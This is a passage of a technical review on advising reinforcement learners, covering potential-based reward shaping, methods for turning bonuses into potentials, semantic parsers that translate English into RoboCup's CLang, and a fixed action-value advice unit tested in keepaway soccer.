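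The equivalence also shows that the guarantee covers only what the learner finally learns, not how long learning takes. When an agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values avoid this if actions have predictable results. A pessimistic potential can therefore slow a learner down badly without changing its best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stressed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential's benefit depends on the learner's initial Q-values and the task's rewards.

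The ideal potential of a state is the largest total reward the learner can expect from it. With this potential, all the shaped values would be zero, so the learner would have almost nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated this ideal on a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and moved the agent in the intended direction 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential also took into account the flags it had already collected. These potentials substantially reduced learning time, but the researchers had to know enough about each task to estimate how many steps remained.

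### Potentials for actions

A potential over states can favour being near the goal, but it cannot express the rule "shoot rather than pass", because both actions start from the same state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan removed this limitation in 2003 by assigning a potential to each state-action pair. They proposed two ways to turn these potentials into rewards.

In look-ahead advice, the extra reward for taking action a in state s is

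F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the learner takes next. This formula has an awkward consequence, which Brys and Taylor, in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, another set of slides, illustrate with the most natural choice of potentials. The designer gives the advised action a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. When the learner takes the advised action, it moves to a situation with potential 0, so its extra reward is 0 − 1 = −1. The advice discourages the very action it recommends.

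Suppose that in BreakAway, shooting from some position is worth 1.2 and passing is worth 0.5, the adviser recommends shooting, and a shot ends the game. With the extra reward of −1, the learner's Q-value for shooting settles at 0.2. A learner that takes the action with the highest Q-value will pass, even though the adviser recommends shooting and shooting earns more task reward.

Wiewiora and colleagues solved this by adding the potential back whenever the learner chooses an action, so that it maximises Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Shooting then scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and beats passing. The learner also chooses correctly when the advice is wrong. If shooting is worth only 0.4, its Q-value settles at −0.6, the sum is 0.4, and the learner passes. Before the learner has any experience, all Q-values are 0, so shooting scores 1, passing scores 0, and the learner follows the advice at the first opportunity.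 *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that Ng and colleagues' guarantee holds for action potentials only with this addition.

Look-ahead advice has the same effect on a tabular Sarsa learner as starting each action's Q-value at Φ(s, a), because the sum of the learner's Q-value and the potential changes exactly as an ordinary Q-value would from that starting point. The 2004 soccer learner added its bonus directly to the action values instead of to the rewards.

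Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action) / γ

An advised action with potential 1 now receives its +1 immediately, if the action before it had potential 0. The next step subtracts 1/γ, which is exactly 1 after discounting. When the discounted extra rewards are summed from any step onwards, everything cancels except a term for the previous action. That action is already over when the learner chooses, so the term cannot favour one option over another, and the learner can choose actions by their Q-values alone, without adding anything back.

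However, the leftover term depends on how the learner reached the current state. The same action in the same state can bring different extra rewards on different visits, so the Q-value has to average over them. This makes look-back advice harder to analyse, and Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the 2003 paper supplied a theoretical framework only for look-ahead advice. In their experiments, Wiewiora and colleagues found that neither method was always better and that the choice should depend on properties of the potential.

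Later researchers extended both methods to learners that store a policy separately from their values. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) again adds the potential back for look-ahead advice, this time when the learner updates its policy, because the updates would otherwise be biased. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that state potentials preserve the best policy even when that policy is stochastic.

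### Turning any bonus into a potential

An adviser is more likely to think "+1 for every shot from close range" than to think in differences between potentials. It is not obvious how to convert the first into the second, even when the learner adds the potentials back. In an example from Harutyunyan and colleagues, an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets both potentials to 1. If one state leads to the other and there is no discounting, the extra reward between them is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement is lost.

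They therefore let the expert write any bonus and had the learner work out the potentials. While it learns Q-values from the task, it also learns a second set of values, Φ, from the negative of the bonus. When these have settled, they satisfy on average

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus. The look-ahead formula now produces the reward that the expert asked for. Suppose two advised steps with a bonus of 1 each follow one another, then nothing more, and γ is 1. The second step has Φ = −1 and the first has Φ = −2. The extra rewards are −1 + 2 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1, so neither vanishes.

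The potentials change during learning. Devlin and Kudenko had shown in 2012 that this is safe for potentials over states. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the potentials along a path cancel, leaving only the initial one. They concluded that if every potential started at 0, the best policy could not change and the learner would have nothing to add back.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every step right or down. A learner that received this bonus directly got worse with practice, because it discovered that it could keep collecting the bonus without reaching the goal. The learner with learned potentials reached the goal sooner than one without advice. In a second task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, and the bonus rewarded it for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning.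 The table gives the average number of steps, either over the last tenth of training or over the whole run:

| Use of advice | Last tenth, best γ for each method | Whole run, best γ for each method | Last tenth, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Bonus added directly | 9,511 | 6,821 | 6,357 |
| Bonus used as the potential | 8,618 | 3,963 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 8,292 | 3,745 |
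| Learned potential | 9,982 | 9,181 | 8,662 |

Learned potentials did best throughout. The method in the third row is the closest to look-ahead advice, and its drop to 80 steps at γ = 0.8 shows how badly sensible advice can work when given in the wrong form. The direct bonus did fairly well here because an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps the pole up, which is the task.

### The failed guarantee

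*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that the argument for learned potentials contained a mistake. The cancellation leaves the initial potential only for the first action. For an action at a later time t, it leaves the potential that the learner has reached by then, which is no longer 0. The Q-values therefore contain the advice, and nothing removes it.

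The same conclusion follows from the method's aim, which is to make the extra reward equal the bonus on average. If it does, the learner maximises the task's reward plus the bonus, the same sum that made the bicycle go round in circles. This problem did not show up in the 2015 experiments because all their advice was good.

Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a grid of four squares by giving the learner a bonus of 1 for every step away from the goal. The learner with learned potentials never settled on the best route, even when they made it explore more. They then corrected the method by adding the current potential back at each choice. The corrected learner found the best route despite the bad advice, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice.

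The potentials cause this slowdown because they keep changing, becoming more and more negative under steady encouragement. Suppose an advised action's potential was −0.5 when it shaped the Q-value, raising that value by 0.5. If the potential has since fallen to −0.8, adding it back lowers the action's score by 0.8. The action now looks 0.3 worse than it is, so the learner avoids it.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The learner keeps the advice out of its Q-values, learns Φ separately as before, and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of games. After that the advice has no influence, so a learner that still explores enough can find the best policy however bad the advice was. PIES overcame the bad advice on the small grid. With good advice, it learned slightly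 faster than an unadvised learner on that grid, and the gain was clearer on the larger grid and the pole.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly the advice faded according to its quality. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 games and good advice over 50. An adviser who already knew whether the advice was good would hardly need protection from bad advice. Brys and Taylor call a broader form of this shaping's "hidden tuning problem". Researchers often use many practice runs to choose what a bonus should reward and how large it should be, but do not count those runs as part of the learning. Brys and Taylor suggest giving the learner many bonuses of different kinds and sizes and combining the resulting Q-values.

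*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both accept the correction that the 2015 conversion can alter the best policy, and the 2026 paper presents PIES as the alternative. But PIES succeeds by temporarily changing the learner's choices instead of turning advice into reward.

### Who wrote the advice

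None of these potentials came from an outside adviser. Ng and colleagues coded their own estimates of distance, Harutyunyan and colleagues coded the rule about moving right or down, and the "experts" in Behboudian and colleagues' experiments were short functions. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose bonuses for behaviour, though, partly because an outside observer could supply them more easily than exact measurements of the pole's angle. They left advice from real people to future work, and expected that people's inconsistent rewards would make it harder to show that the potentials settle.

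In other systems, people supplied extra reward, but usually by reacting to single moments. Najar and Chetouani's classification lists no system that turned a person's general rules into reward. The systems that changed the reward used suggestions of single actions, as Clouse and Utgoff's did, or scores for what the learner had just done. Kim and Scassellati's 2007 system, for example, classified a speaker's tone of voice as approval or disapproval and converted it into a number. Knox and Stone trained a model to predict a person's scores so that the learner could use the predictions when the person was absent. In one version, they added the predicted score to the task's reward with a weight that shrank over time.

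Harutyunyan and colleagues object that such systems generally add the human signal without using potentials, so the invariance proof does not apply to them. A trainer who praises every step towards the goal and ignores every step away could recreate the bicycle's problem.

In 2014, MacGlashan and colleagues built a system that learned to translate written English commands into reward functions from examples that paired each command with a demonstration. The system used the command to identify which task the person wanted from a set it already had. The command therefore set the goal, and the learner had no separate task reward it could use to detect a wrong command.

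## Translating English into a formal advice language

A learner that takes advice in English needs a semantic parser, a program that translates ordinary sentences into formal expressions. Kuhlmann and colleagues planned to translate English advice into CLang, RoboCup's coach language, for their soccer learner ten years before MacGlashan and colleagues built their system. Raymond Mooney's group at the University of Texas at Austin worked on the translation.

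### The coach competition and its language

*Integration of Advice in an Action Selection Architecture* (Carpenter, 2002) reports that RoboCup introduced a standard coach language and a competition for coaches in 2001. The coaches were computer programs, like the players. *The UT Austin Villa 2003 Champion Simulator Coach* (Kuhlmann, Stone and Lallinger, 2005) describes the coach that won the 2003 competition, and the competition itself. The 12 coaches all advised the same team. Each coach could study log files of past games by an opponent the organisers had chosen, and then advised the team in three ten-minute games per round against that opponent. The organisers ranked the coaches by the team's goals minus the opponent's.

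In competitions before 2003, even the best result with a coach was worse than the result without advice. Kuhlmann and Stone, in *Coaching a Learning Soccer Agent in the RoboCup Simulator*, suggest that those teams were already competent and had little to gain from advice. To give the coaches more influence, the 2003 organisers put together a team of players with little strategy of their own, drawn from three universities.

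Coaches and players from different research groups needed a common language with precise meanings. RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Coach*, a chapter of the simulator's manual, explains that a CLang rule joins a condition to one or more directives. One rule in Kuhlmann and colleagues' 2004 paper tells player 4 to pass to either player 2 or player 10 whenever it has the ball. In CLang, the rule is:

((bowner our {4}) (do our {4} (pass {2 10})))

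The first part is the condition, in which "bowner" stands for "ball owner". The second part is the directive, which names the players it applies to and the action they should take. A directive can also forbid an action, with "dont" in place of "do". For example, "No one pass to the goalie" becomes:

((bowner our {0}) (dont our {0} (pass {1})))

Here 0 stands for any player on the team, and the goalkeeper wears number 1. Other conditions refer to the positions of the ball and the players, and a coach can combine several conditions with "and".

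The simulator limits how often a coach can speak so that the coach cannot control every move. During play, a coach can send one message of each main type every 30 seconds, and the players receive each message five seconds later. CLang therefore suits general rules better than instructions for a single moment.

CLang was less suitable for people. It identifies players by their shirt numbers, whereas a person might say "the left winger", so the winning coach had to track which number was playing in which role and resend its rules when players swapped roles. Simple ideas could also be clumsy to express. A coach had to describe a circle as an arc that starts at radius 0 and turns through 360 degrees.

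Mooney's group wrote an extended version of CLang, documented in the University of Texas at Austin's *CLang*. The extended version has direct expressions for a circle, "the left half of this region" and "all our players except these". A program can convert each into standard CLang.

### From CLang to English and back

Kuhlmann and colleagues thought that writing a parser by hand would be manageable for a task as restricted as soccer coaching, but very laborious. They preferred a program that learns to translate English into CLang from example pairs of sentences and expressions, partly because it could adapt to the way a particular user speaks. Mooney (2004) pointed out in *Learning Semantic Parsers* that few researchers were working on such programs.

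Mooney's group had already developed two learning systems for other tasks. CHILL learns a parser through inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. WOLFIE learns the dictionary of word meanings that CHILL needs.

To get examples for soccer, the researchers took CLang statements that coaches had sent in the 2003 competition and translated them into English. The 2004 paper reports 500 such pairs, but *Learning Transformation Rules for Semantic Parsing* (Kate, Wong and colleagues, 2004) reports that four annotators translated 560 statements and that the researchers kept only the 300 shortest, because the longest ones produced confusing English. The 300 were 202 rules, 38 definitions of conditions and 60 definitions of regions. Later papers also used 300 pairs, but their English sentences averaged 22.5 words instead of 18.8, so the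 collection must have changed.

Because the annotators started from CLang, every English sentence in the collection had a CLang equivalent. A person watching a game might say "don't panic when they press you", which has no obvious equivalent. The sentences also reflect what coaching programs had sent, which may differ from what a person would think to say. Results on this collection therefore show how well a parser can recover CLang from an English description of it, and probably overestimate how well the parser would translate spontaneous advice.

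### One sentence, step by step

The group's simplest new parser was SILT (Semantic Interpretation by Learning Transformations). Its rules repeatedly replace part of a sentence with a piece of CLang until only a complete CLang expression remains. Each piece carries a label from CLang's grammar, such as CONDITION or ACTION, which later rules can refer to.

Kate and colleagues demonstrate the method on "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10." SILT first marks the numbers, so that a pattern containing N can match any of them. It then applies four rules:

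| Step | Words that match | CLang expression | Sentence after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player N has the ball | CONDITION: (bowner our {2}) | If CONDITION, player 2 should pass to player 10. |
| 2 | pass to player N | ACTION: (pass {10}) | If CONDITION, player 2 should ACTION. |
| 3 | player N should ACTION | DIRECTIVE: (do our {2} (pass {10})) | If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE. |
| 4 | If CONDITION, DIRECTIVE. | RULE: ((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10}))) | RULE |

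The labels allow a few rules to cover many sentences. The rule in step 3 works for shooting as well as passing, because it only requires an ACTION. However, each step depends on the earlier ones. If the sentence were "player 2 should find player 10" and SILT had no rule for this use of "find", it could not produce an ACTION, and steps 3 and 4 would fail too.

SILT learns a separate set of rules for each construction in CLang's grammar. It collects the sentences whose CLang versions contain the construction and looks for words that they share in the same order. Take these two sentences about where a player should stand, in which SILT has already replaced the numbers and regions with labels:

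During a penalty kick position player N at REGION.

Whenever the ball is in REGION the position of player N should be at REGION.

The shared sequence is "position, player, N, at, REGION". SILT turns this into a pattern that allows one extra word after "position", to fit "of", and two after N, to fit "should be". To select long patterns with few gaps, it adds one point for each shared item and subtracts 0.4 for each extra word allowed, so this pattern scores 5 − 3 × 0.4 = 3.8. SILT then keeps merging patterns, favouring those that match many sentences with the construction and few without it.

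### How often the parsers were right

Kuhlmann and colleagues tested SILT by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the pairs into ten parts and tested the parser on each part after training it on the other nine. SILT translated about a third of the new sentences completely correctly and got most of the others largely right.

Kate and colleagues report precision, the share of the parser's complete translations that are correct, and recall, the share of all test sentences that it translates correctly. SILT's precision was 91.1%, but its recall was 37.6% because it often failed to finish a translation. Even on its training sentences, its recall was only 49.3%. An imperfect rule at an early step often changed the sentence in ways that prevented later rules from matching.

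The group then developed statistical parsers, which compare many possible translations and choose the most probable. *Learning for Semantic Parsing with Statistical Machine Translation* (Wong and Mooney, 2006) presents WASP, which treats CLang as a foreign language. WASP first uses a model from machine translation to estimate which English words correspond to which CLang constructions. It then uses these links to extract paired rules, such as one that pairs "TEAM player NUMBER has the ball" with "(bowner TEAM {NUMBER})". It combines these rules to build the English sentence and its CLang translation at the same time.

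Translation is harder when English and CLang group words differently. In "our left penalty area", the word "left" stands between "our" and "penalty area", but CLang first forms "our penalty area" and then takes its left half. WASP handles this by learning one longer rule for the whole phrase. If it has to do this often, its rules become too specific to help with new sentences.

KRISP, which Kate and Mooney (2006) describe in *Using String-Kernels for Learning Semantic Parsers*, uses classifiers instead of fixed patterns. For each construction in CLang, it trains a classifier to estimate how likely a group of words is to express that construction. The estimate depends on how many word sequences, including sequences with gaps, the group shares with the training examples. KRISP then looks for the most probable way to combine the constructions into a complete translation.

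KRISP can tolerate a missing or unexpected word. Kate and Mooney simulated the errors of a speech recogniser by adding, dropping and replacing words in the test sentences. As errors increased, KRISP's accuracy fell much more slowly than that of the other parsers they tested. This tolerance would matter if advisers spoke instead of typing.

Wong (2007), in *Learning for Semantic Parsing and Natural Language Generation Using Statistical Machine Translation*, compares several parsers on the 300 pairs. The table adds SILT's 2004 result and Kate and Mooney's result for CHILL. Precision and recall determine the last two columns, apart from rounding:

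| Parser | Precision | Recall | Wrong translations per 100 sentences | No translation per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILL, 160 training pairs | 49.2% | 12.7% | 13 | 74 |
| SILT, 2004 version | 91.1% | 37.6% | 4 | 59 |
| SILT, 2005 version | 83.9% | 50.7% | 10 | 40 |
| KRISP | 85.2% | 61.9% | 11 | 27 |
| WASP | 88.9% | 61.9% | 8 | 30 |
| SCISSOR | 90.0% | 80.7% | 9 | 10 |

CHILL ran out of memory with more than 160 examples. Wong attributes its poor results to sentence length. CHILL parses a sentence from beginning to end, so if it can't parse the beginning, it can't parse the rest.

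SCISSOR, another parser from Mooney's group, had by far the highest recall, but it needed more human work because someone had to supply a tree showing both the grammar and the meaning of each training sentence. WASP's precision rose to 94.6% and its recall to 65.0% when people marked which words corresponded to which CLang constructions.

Between 2004 and 2007 the parsers learned to translate many more sentences but did not produce fewer wrong translations. SILT's 2004 version made the fewest errors per 100 sentences, mainly because it so often produced no translation. The collection changed after 2004, so the comparison is approximate.

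### What a small error does to advice

Kate and colleagues preferred no translation to a wrong one, because players who receive no advice continue as before, while wrong advice may make them play worse. If the system reports that it couldn't translate a sentence, the adviser can also rephrase it. A wrong translation is harder to notice because it is usually a valid instruction.

Suppose a parser loses the negation in "No one pass to the goalie". It then produces:

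((bowner our {0}) (do our {0} (pass {1})))

This tells every player to pass to the goalkeeper, and it differs from the correct version only in having "do" instead of "dont". A wrong number can cause a similar error. If {10} becomes {1} in the sentence about player 2, that player will pass back to its own goalkeeper instead of to player 10.

For this reason, partial correctness is a poor measure of whether advice is usable. Kate and colleagues also scored partial translations, by comparing their parts with those of the correct translation. On this measure, SILT had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 76.1%. But the reversed advice about the goalkeeper would score well too, because nearly all its parts are right. Wong counted a CLang translation as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from the order of items joined by words such as "and". This stricter test may reject some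 correct translations, since CLang can sometimes express the same idea in two ways.

The chance of a translation error grows with the number of sentences an adviser gives. If WASP has a 0.619 probability of translating each sentence correctly, and errors are independent, it has a 9% chance of translating five sentences without a mistake or a failure. The chance that at least one of the five becomes a wrong instruction is about 33%. SCISSOR has a 34% chance of translating all five correctly.

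A system could reduce the risk by checking its translations before acting on them. KRISP, WASP and SCISSOR all attach a confidence score to each translation, so a system could use only the translations with the highest scores and ask the adviser to rephrase the rest of the advice. Wong also ran WASP in reverse to produce English from CLang. A system with such a program could have read its interpretation back to the adviser, who might have noticed that "no one" had become "everyone".

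### The missing test

The 2004 paper reports the parser and the soccer learner separately. In the learning experiments, the researchers wrote the advice as CLang rules after watching the players. No experiment measured how advice translated from English by the parser affected play. Kuhlmann and colleagues' slides for the paper list the translation from English as future work.

The later evaluations in Kate and Mooney, Wong and Mooney, and Wong's thesis all compare the parsers' output with reference translations, and no later experiment appears to have connected one of these parsers to the soccer learner. Such a test would also have needed sentences suited to the learner's game, keepaway, in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The collection came from full matches with eleven players on each side.

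A parser's accuracy alone does not show how much its errors would hurt a reinforcement learner. The players in the coach competition generally followed the advice they received, so a wrong translation could hurt them throughout a game. A reinforcement learner can discover that an instruction loses the ball and stop following it, so it might tolerate a parser that gets 8 or 9 sentences in 100 wrong. It would still lose reward before then, and nobody measured how much.

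*Conditioning collective behaviors with human-understandable instructions* describes a later RoboCup system that does use language to direct play. It matches typed or spoken commands to fixed templates, converts them into logical constraints and replans whenever a new command arrives. The robots follow the plan but do not learn from reward whether a command was good. Mooney returned to language and reinforcement learning in 2019, with Prasoon Goyal and Scott Niekum. A University of Texas at Austin publication list gives their paper's title as *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

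## Advice as a fixed bonus on action values

When a CLang advice rule applies, Kuhlmann and colleagues' soccer learner adds a fixed number to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts it from the value of an action the rule advises against. This is simpler than adding units to a neural network, as RATLE does, or designing an extra reward.

### Three keepers against two takers

The learner plays keepaway, a small task in the RoboCup simulator. Three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a 20-by-20-metre square. The takers start in one corner and the keepers in the other three, with the ball next to one keeper. An episode ends when the takers win the ball or it leaves the square. The simulator adds random noise to what the players see and do. *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) describes the task in detail.

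Only the keeper with the ball has a choice. It can hold the ball, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one. Fixed routines control everything else. A keeper without the ball runs to it if it can get there before its teammates, and otherwise moves into open space. Both takers run straight at the ball.

The keeper with the ball describes the situation with 13 numbers:

- the distance of each of the five players from the centre of the square
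- its own distance from each of the other four players
- the distance from each teammate to the nearest taker
- for each teammate, the smallest angle between the line to that teammate and the line to a taker

The reward is the number of 100-millisecond steps since the keeper's last decision. Rewards are not discounted, so a Q-value estimates how much longer the team will keep the ball. Each keeper learns its own Q-values from its own experience.

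The keepers learn by Sarsa with tile coding, which uses the same kind of overlapping bins as the BreakAway attackers. Stone and colleagues divided each feature 32 times into intervals about 3 metres or 10 degrees wide, shifting the intervals slightly each time. Each interval has a weight for each action. With 13 features, any situation falls into 13 × 32 = 416 intervals, and the value of an action is the sum of their weights for that action.

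This learner already played fairly well without advice. In *Keepaway Soccer*, Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2005) trained it 24 times, and after 30 hours of simulated play the keepers kept the ball for an average of 15.7 seconds. Keepers that chose actions at random kept it for 7.5 seconds, and keepers that always held it lost it after 3.4 seconds. Keepers following a simple hand-written policy, which held the ball when no taker was near and otherwise passed to the most open teammate, kept it for 8.3 seconds.

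### The advice unit

Kuhlmann and colleagues added a component called the advice unit beside the function approximator. Whenever a keeper has to choose an action, the advice unit starts with a value of 0 for each action and checks every rule against the state of the game. A rule that applies changes the value of its action by 2.0, up or down. The system then adds the unit's values to the learned ones:

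Q(s, a) = F(s, a) + A(s, a)

F is the part the learner adjusts, and A is the fixed advice. The learner uses their sum both to choose actions and to calculate its errors.

One of their rules tells a keeper to hold the ball if no taker is within 8 metres. In CLang, its condition is:

(ppos opp {0} 0 0 (arc (pt self) 0 8 0 360))

The condition is true when no opponents are within 8 metres of the player. The directive is (do our {0} (hold)). If the condition is true and F gives holding a value of 7, the keeper adds a bonus of 2 and treats holding as worth 9.

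The idea came from the coach competition. According to Kuhlmann and Stone, the players on their own team gave each possible action a score based on its value and its chance of success. Advice raised or lowered these scores, and the player took the highest-scoring action. For keepaway, they first considered raising the tile-coding weights that corresponded to the advice, or attaching an extra network as KBANN would. Both would have required translating CLang into the learner's internal features. The advice unit avoids this by evaluating CLang conditions directly.

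The strength of the 2.0 bonus is hard to judge because Kuhlmann and colleagues describe action values as expected episode durations but don't give a unit. If they measured durations in seconds, the bonus equaled two more seconds of possession. If they counted 100-millisecond steps, as in the 2005 description of the task, it equaled only 0.2 seconds, which is little in a 15-second episode. They don't report trying other bonus sizes.

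### How the learner can cancel a bonus

Suppose the rule applies and the team would keep the ball for another 11 seconds if the keeper held it. Sarsa moves the sum of F and A towards 11. Since A is fixed at 2, F settles at 9. In a similar situation where the rule doesn't apply, F has to reach 11 by itself.

The learner can overcome wrong advice in the same way. Suppose it has learned that holding is worth 11 and passing is worth 12, and then an adviser adds the rule about holding. The value of holding rises to 13, so the keeper holds. The result is worth 11, an error of −2. With the learning rate of 0.125 that Stone and colleagues used, F falls by 0.25 after this first attempt. After six such attempts, the value of holding has fallen to 11.9, so the keeper passes again.

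In RATLE, experience weakens the link that carries the advice, whereas a fixed bonus keeps the rule at full strength and the learner offsets it by learning an opposite correction in F. This works only if F can change by −2 in the situations where the rule applies without changing elsewhere.

Kuhlmann and colleagues expected the learner to be able to "unlearn" advice, but didn't test this with deliberately bad rules. Their slides for the paper list unlearning bad advice as a future improvement.

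### The bonus as a form of shaping

The advice unit has the same effect as one of the shaping methods, even though it doesn't change the reward. Kuhlmann and colleagues don't make this connection, but the derivation below shows that it follows from the Sarsa rule alone.

Sarsa calculates its error from the sum of F and A:

error = r + γ[F(s′, a′) + A(s′, a′)] − [F(s, a) + A(s, a)]

Moving the two advice terms next to the reward gives:

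error = [r + γA(s′, a′) − A(s, a)] + γF(s′, a′) − F(s, a)

This is the error of an ordinary Sarsa learner that has only F and receives the reward in the first bracket. The extra reward, γA(s′, a′) − A(s, a), is the look-ahead advice proposed in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003), with A as the potential. The keeper chooses actions by F + A, which adds the potential back at each choice, as look-ahead advice requires. Because A has no weights to adjust, the fixed bonus and look-ahead advice make the same corrections to F, whether F is stored in a table or uses tile coding.

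In keepaway, γ is 1. If a keeper holds the ball twice in a row on advice, the first hold brings an extra reward of 2 − 2 = 0. If a taker then comes within 8 metres and the keeper passes without advice, the second hold brings 0 − 2 = −2. The value F learns for each of these holds is therefore 2 too low, and the bonus makes up the difference. Sarsa counts the value after an episode ends as 0, so the potential at the end is also 0, as shaping requires.

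Peter Stone, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, later studied the same formula with Bradley Knox. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tests eight ways of combining their model of a trainer's scores with Sarsa. In one of them, the model replaces the rules in A. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) calls this method Q augmentation and states that it is equivalent to look-ahead advice if there are finitely many states and actions, and if adding the same number to the values of all actions doesn't change the learner's choice.

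They also compared it with a bonus that affects only the choice of action, not the error calculation. The choice-only bonus led to significantly more reward on both tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and balancing a pole. However, they made this bonus fade over time and kept the other constant, so the fading may explain part of the difference.

A bonus used only for choosing actions has to fade, because the learner cannot cancel it. In the example above, F would correctly settle at 11 for holding and 12 for passing, but a permanent bonus of 2 would raise holding to 13 and make the keeper hold every time. The fading weight in PIES prevents the same problem. The advice unit does not need to fade its bonus, because the bonus is part of the estimate that the learner corrects from experience.

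### Four pieces of advice

Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote four rules after watching the keepers train. They call the rules "first thoughts" and did not tune them extensively. For example, they noticed that keepers passed too often early in training, even when the takers were too far away to be a threat, so they wrote the hold advice to discourage this. They wrote the edge advice to prevent passes that random noise could easily send out of play.

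They tested each rule separately in five training runs and compared these with five runs without advice. The runs started from different random settings of the function approximator and lasted up to about 30 simulated hours. All three keepers received the advice at the start and kept it throughout.

| Advice | Rule | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold the ball if no taker is within 8 metres. | Consistently longer possession, but no faster learning |
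| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if there are no takers in that quarter. | Longer possession, but no faster learning |
| Lane | Pass to a teammate if there are no takers in a triangle that widens from the passer towards the receiver. | A smaller improvement |
| Edge | Don't pass to a teammate if both players are in the same 5-metre strip along a side of the field. | No consistent benefit, though one run seemed to improve |

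Kuhlmann and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without significance tests. In the 2005 benchmark, the final averages of the 24 unadvised runs had a standard deviation of 2.8 seconds. If the 2004 runs varied as much, the difference between two groups of five runs would have to be about 4 seconds to be significant at the 95% level. This is only a rough estimate, because the benchmark used different underlying player software.

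The result for hold advice may be stronger than this calculation suggests, since the researchers describe the improvement as consistent. If all five advised runs finished above all five unadvised ones, the probability of that happening by chance alone would be 1 in 252. The smaller gain from lane advice is less certain.

These tests show that a few simple rules from people who knew the game well could probably improve a good learner. They show little about other advisers, because the researchers knew CLang and the simulator and had watched this learner's mistakes.

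### Better results but no faster learning

The theory of shaping suggests that look-ahead advice should affect the speed of learning but not the final policy, at least for a tabular learner. Good advice in keepaway did the opposite, raising final performance without speeding up learning. Kuhlmann and Stone had hoped for quicker learning, and in the 2004 paper they called its absence surprising.

For hold advice, a plausible reason is that it mainly helps with what keepers soon learn anyway. Stone and colleagues observed that keepers quickly learn roughly how long to hold the ball, and then slowly learn finer distinctions about when to pass and to whom. Hold advice leaves them to learn those distinctions by themselves.

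The higher final level is harder to explain. Perhaps the three keepers influence one another's learning. If one keeper holds the ball longer, its teammates face different situations and may learn different habits. The team can then settle into a different style of play.

Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, trained takers with potential-based rewards for either spreading out or dividing the work, with one taker tackling while the rest marked the keepers. Over at least 25 runs per condition, the shaped takers reached a stable way of playing sooner than takers without shaping. In games of four keepers against three takers, they also ended up winning the ball faster.

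Devlin and colleagues explain that potentials don't change a game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no player can do better by changing only its own policy. But a game can have several equilibria, some better for the team than others, and shaping can change which one the players reach, so it can lead them to a worse one.

An experiment by Stone and colleagues provides some evidence against this explanation in keepaway. They trained one keeper beside two teammates that had already learned, and compared this team with teams in which two or three keepers learned at once. The single learner improved much faster, but all the teams eventually reached about the same level, so learning together did not by itself seem to trap the keepers in a poor style of play. However, each condition had only three runs, and the experienced teammates had also learned as part of a team.

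Another possibility is that the function approximator limited the learner. It sums a separate contribution from each feature, so it cannot properly represent a rule that depends on a combination of features. Lane advice depends on such a combination, because a taker close to the line of the pass is a danger in front of the receiver but not far behind it. The advice unit can apply its bonus to exactly the dangerous or safe combinations, which gives the learner distinctions it could not have learned.

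Later work suggests that tile coding left room for improvement. Jung and Polani, in *Learning RoboCup-Keepaway with Kernels*, used a different function approximator and training method and clearly outperformed the best earlier results with tile coding on the same three-against-two task. But this explanation doesn't work for hold advice, which depends on a single distance.

### Information that the learner lacked

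The advice unit also had more information than the learner. It could check its rules against the full state of the game, including every player's position, while F used only the 13 features. Kuhlmann and colleagues consider this an advantage because an adviser doesn't have to use the learner's features. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, since an improvement could come from the extra information instead of the adviser's judgement.

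Edge advice can distinguish between states that have identical features. Suppose two keepers are both 7.8 metres to the right of the field's centre, one of them 4.5 metres up and the other 4.5 metres down. They share the right-hand strip, so the rule applies. Now rotate all the players by 45 degrees around the centre. One keeper is still in the right-hand strip, but the other is in the top strip, so the rule no longer applies. All 13 features stay the same because they measure only distances and angles between the players and the centre. Without advice, the learner has to give a pass the same value in both cases.

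Quadrant advice uses the same kind of information, since a rotation can move players into different quarters. Hold advice adds no information, because it depends only on the distance to the nearest taker, which is one of the 13 features.

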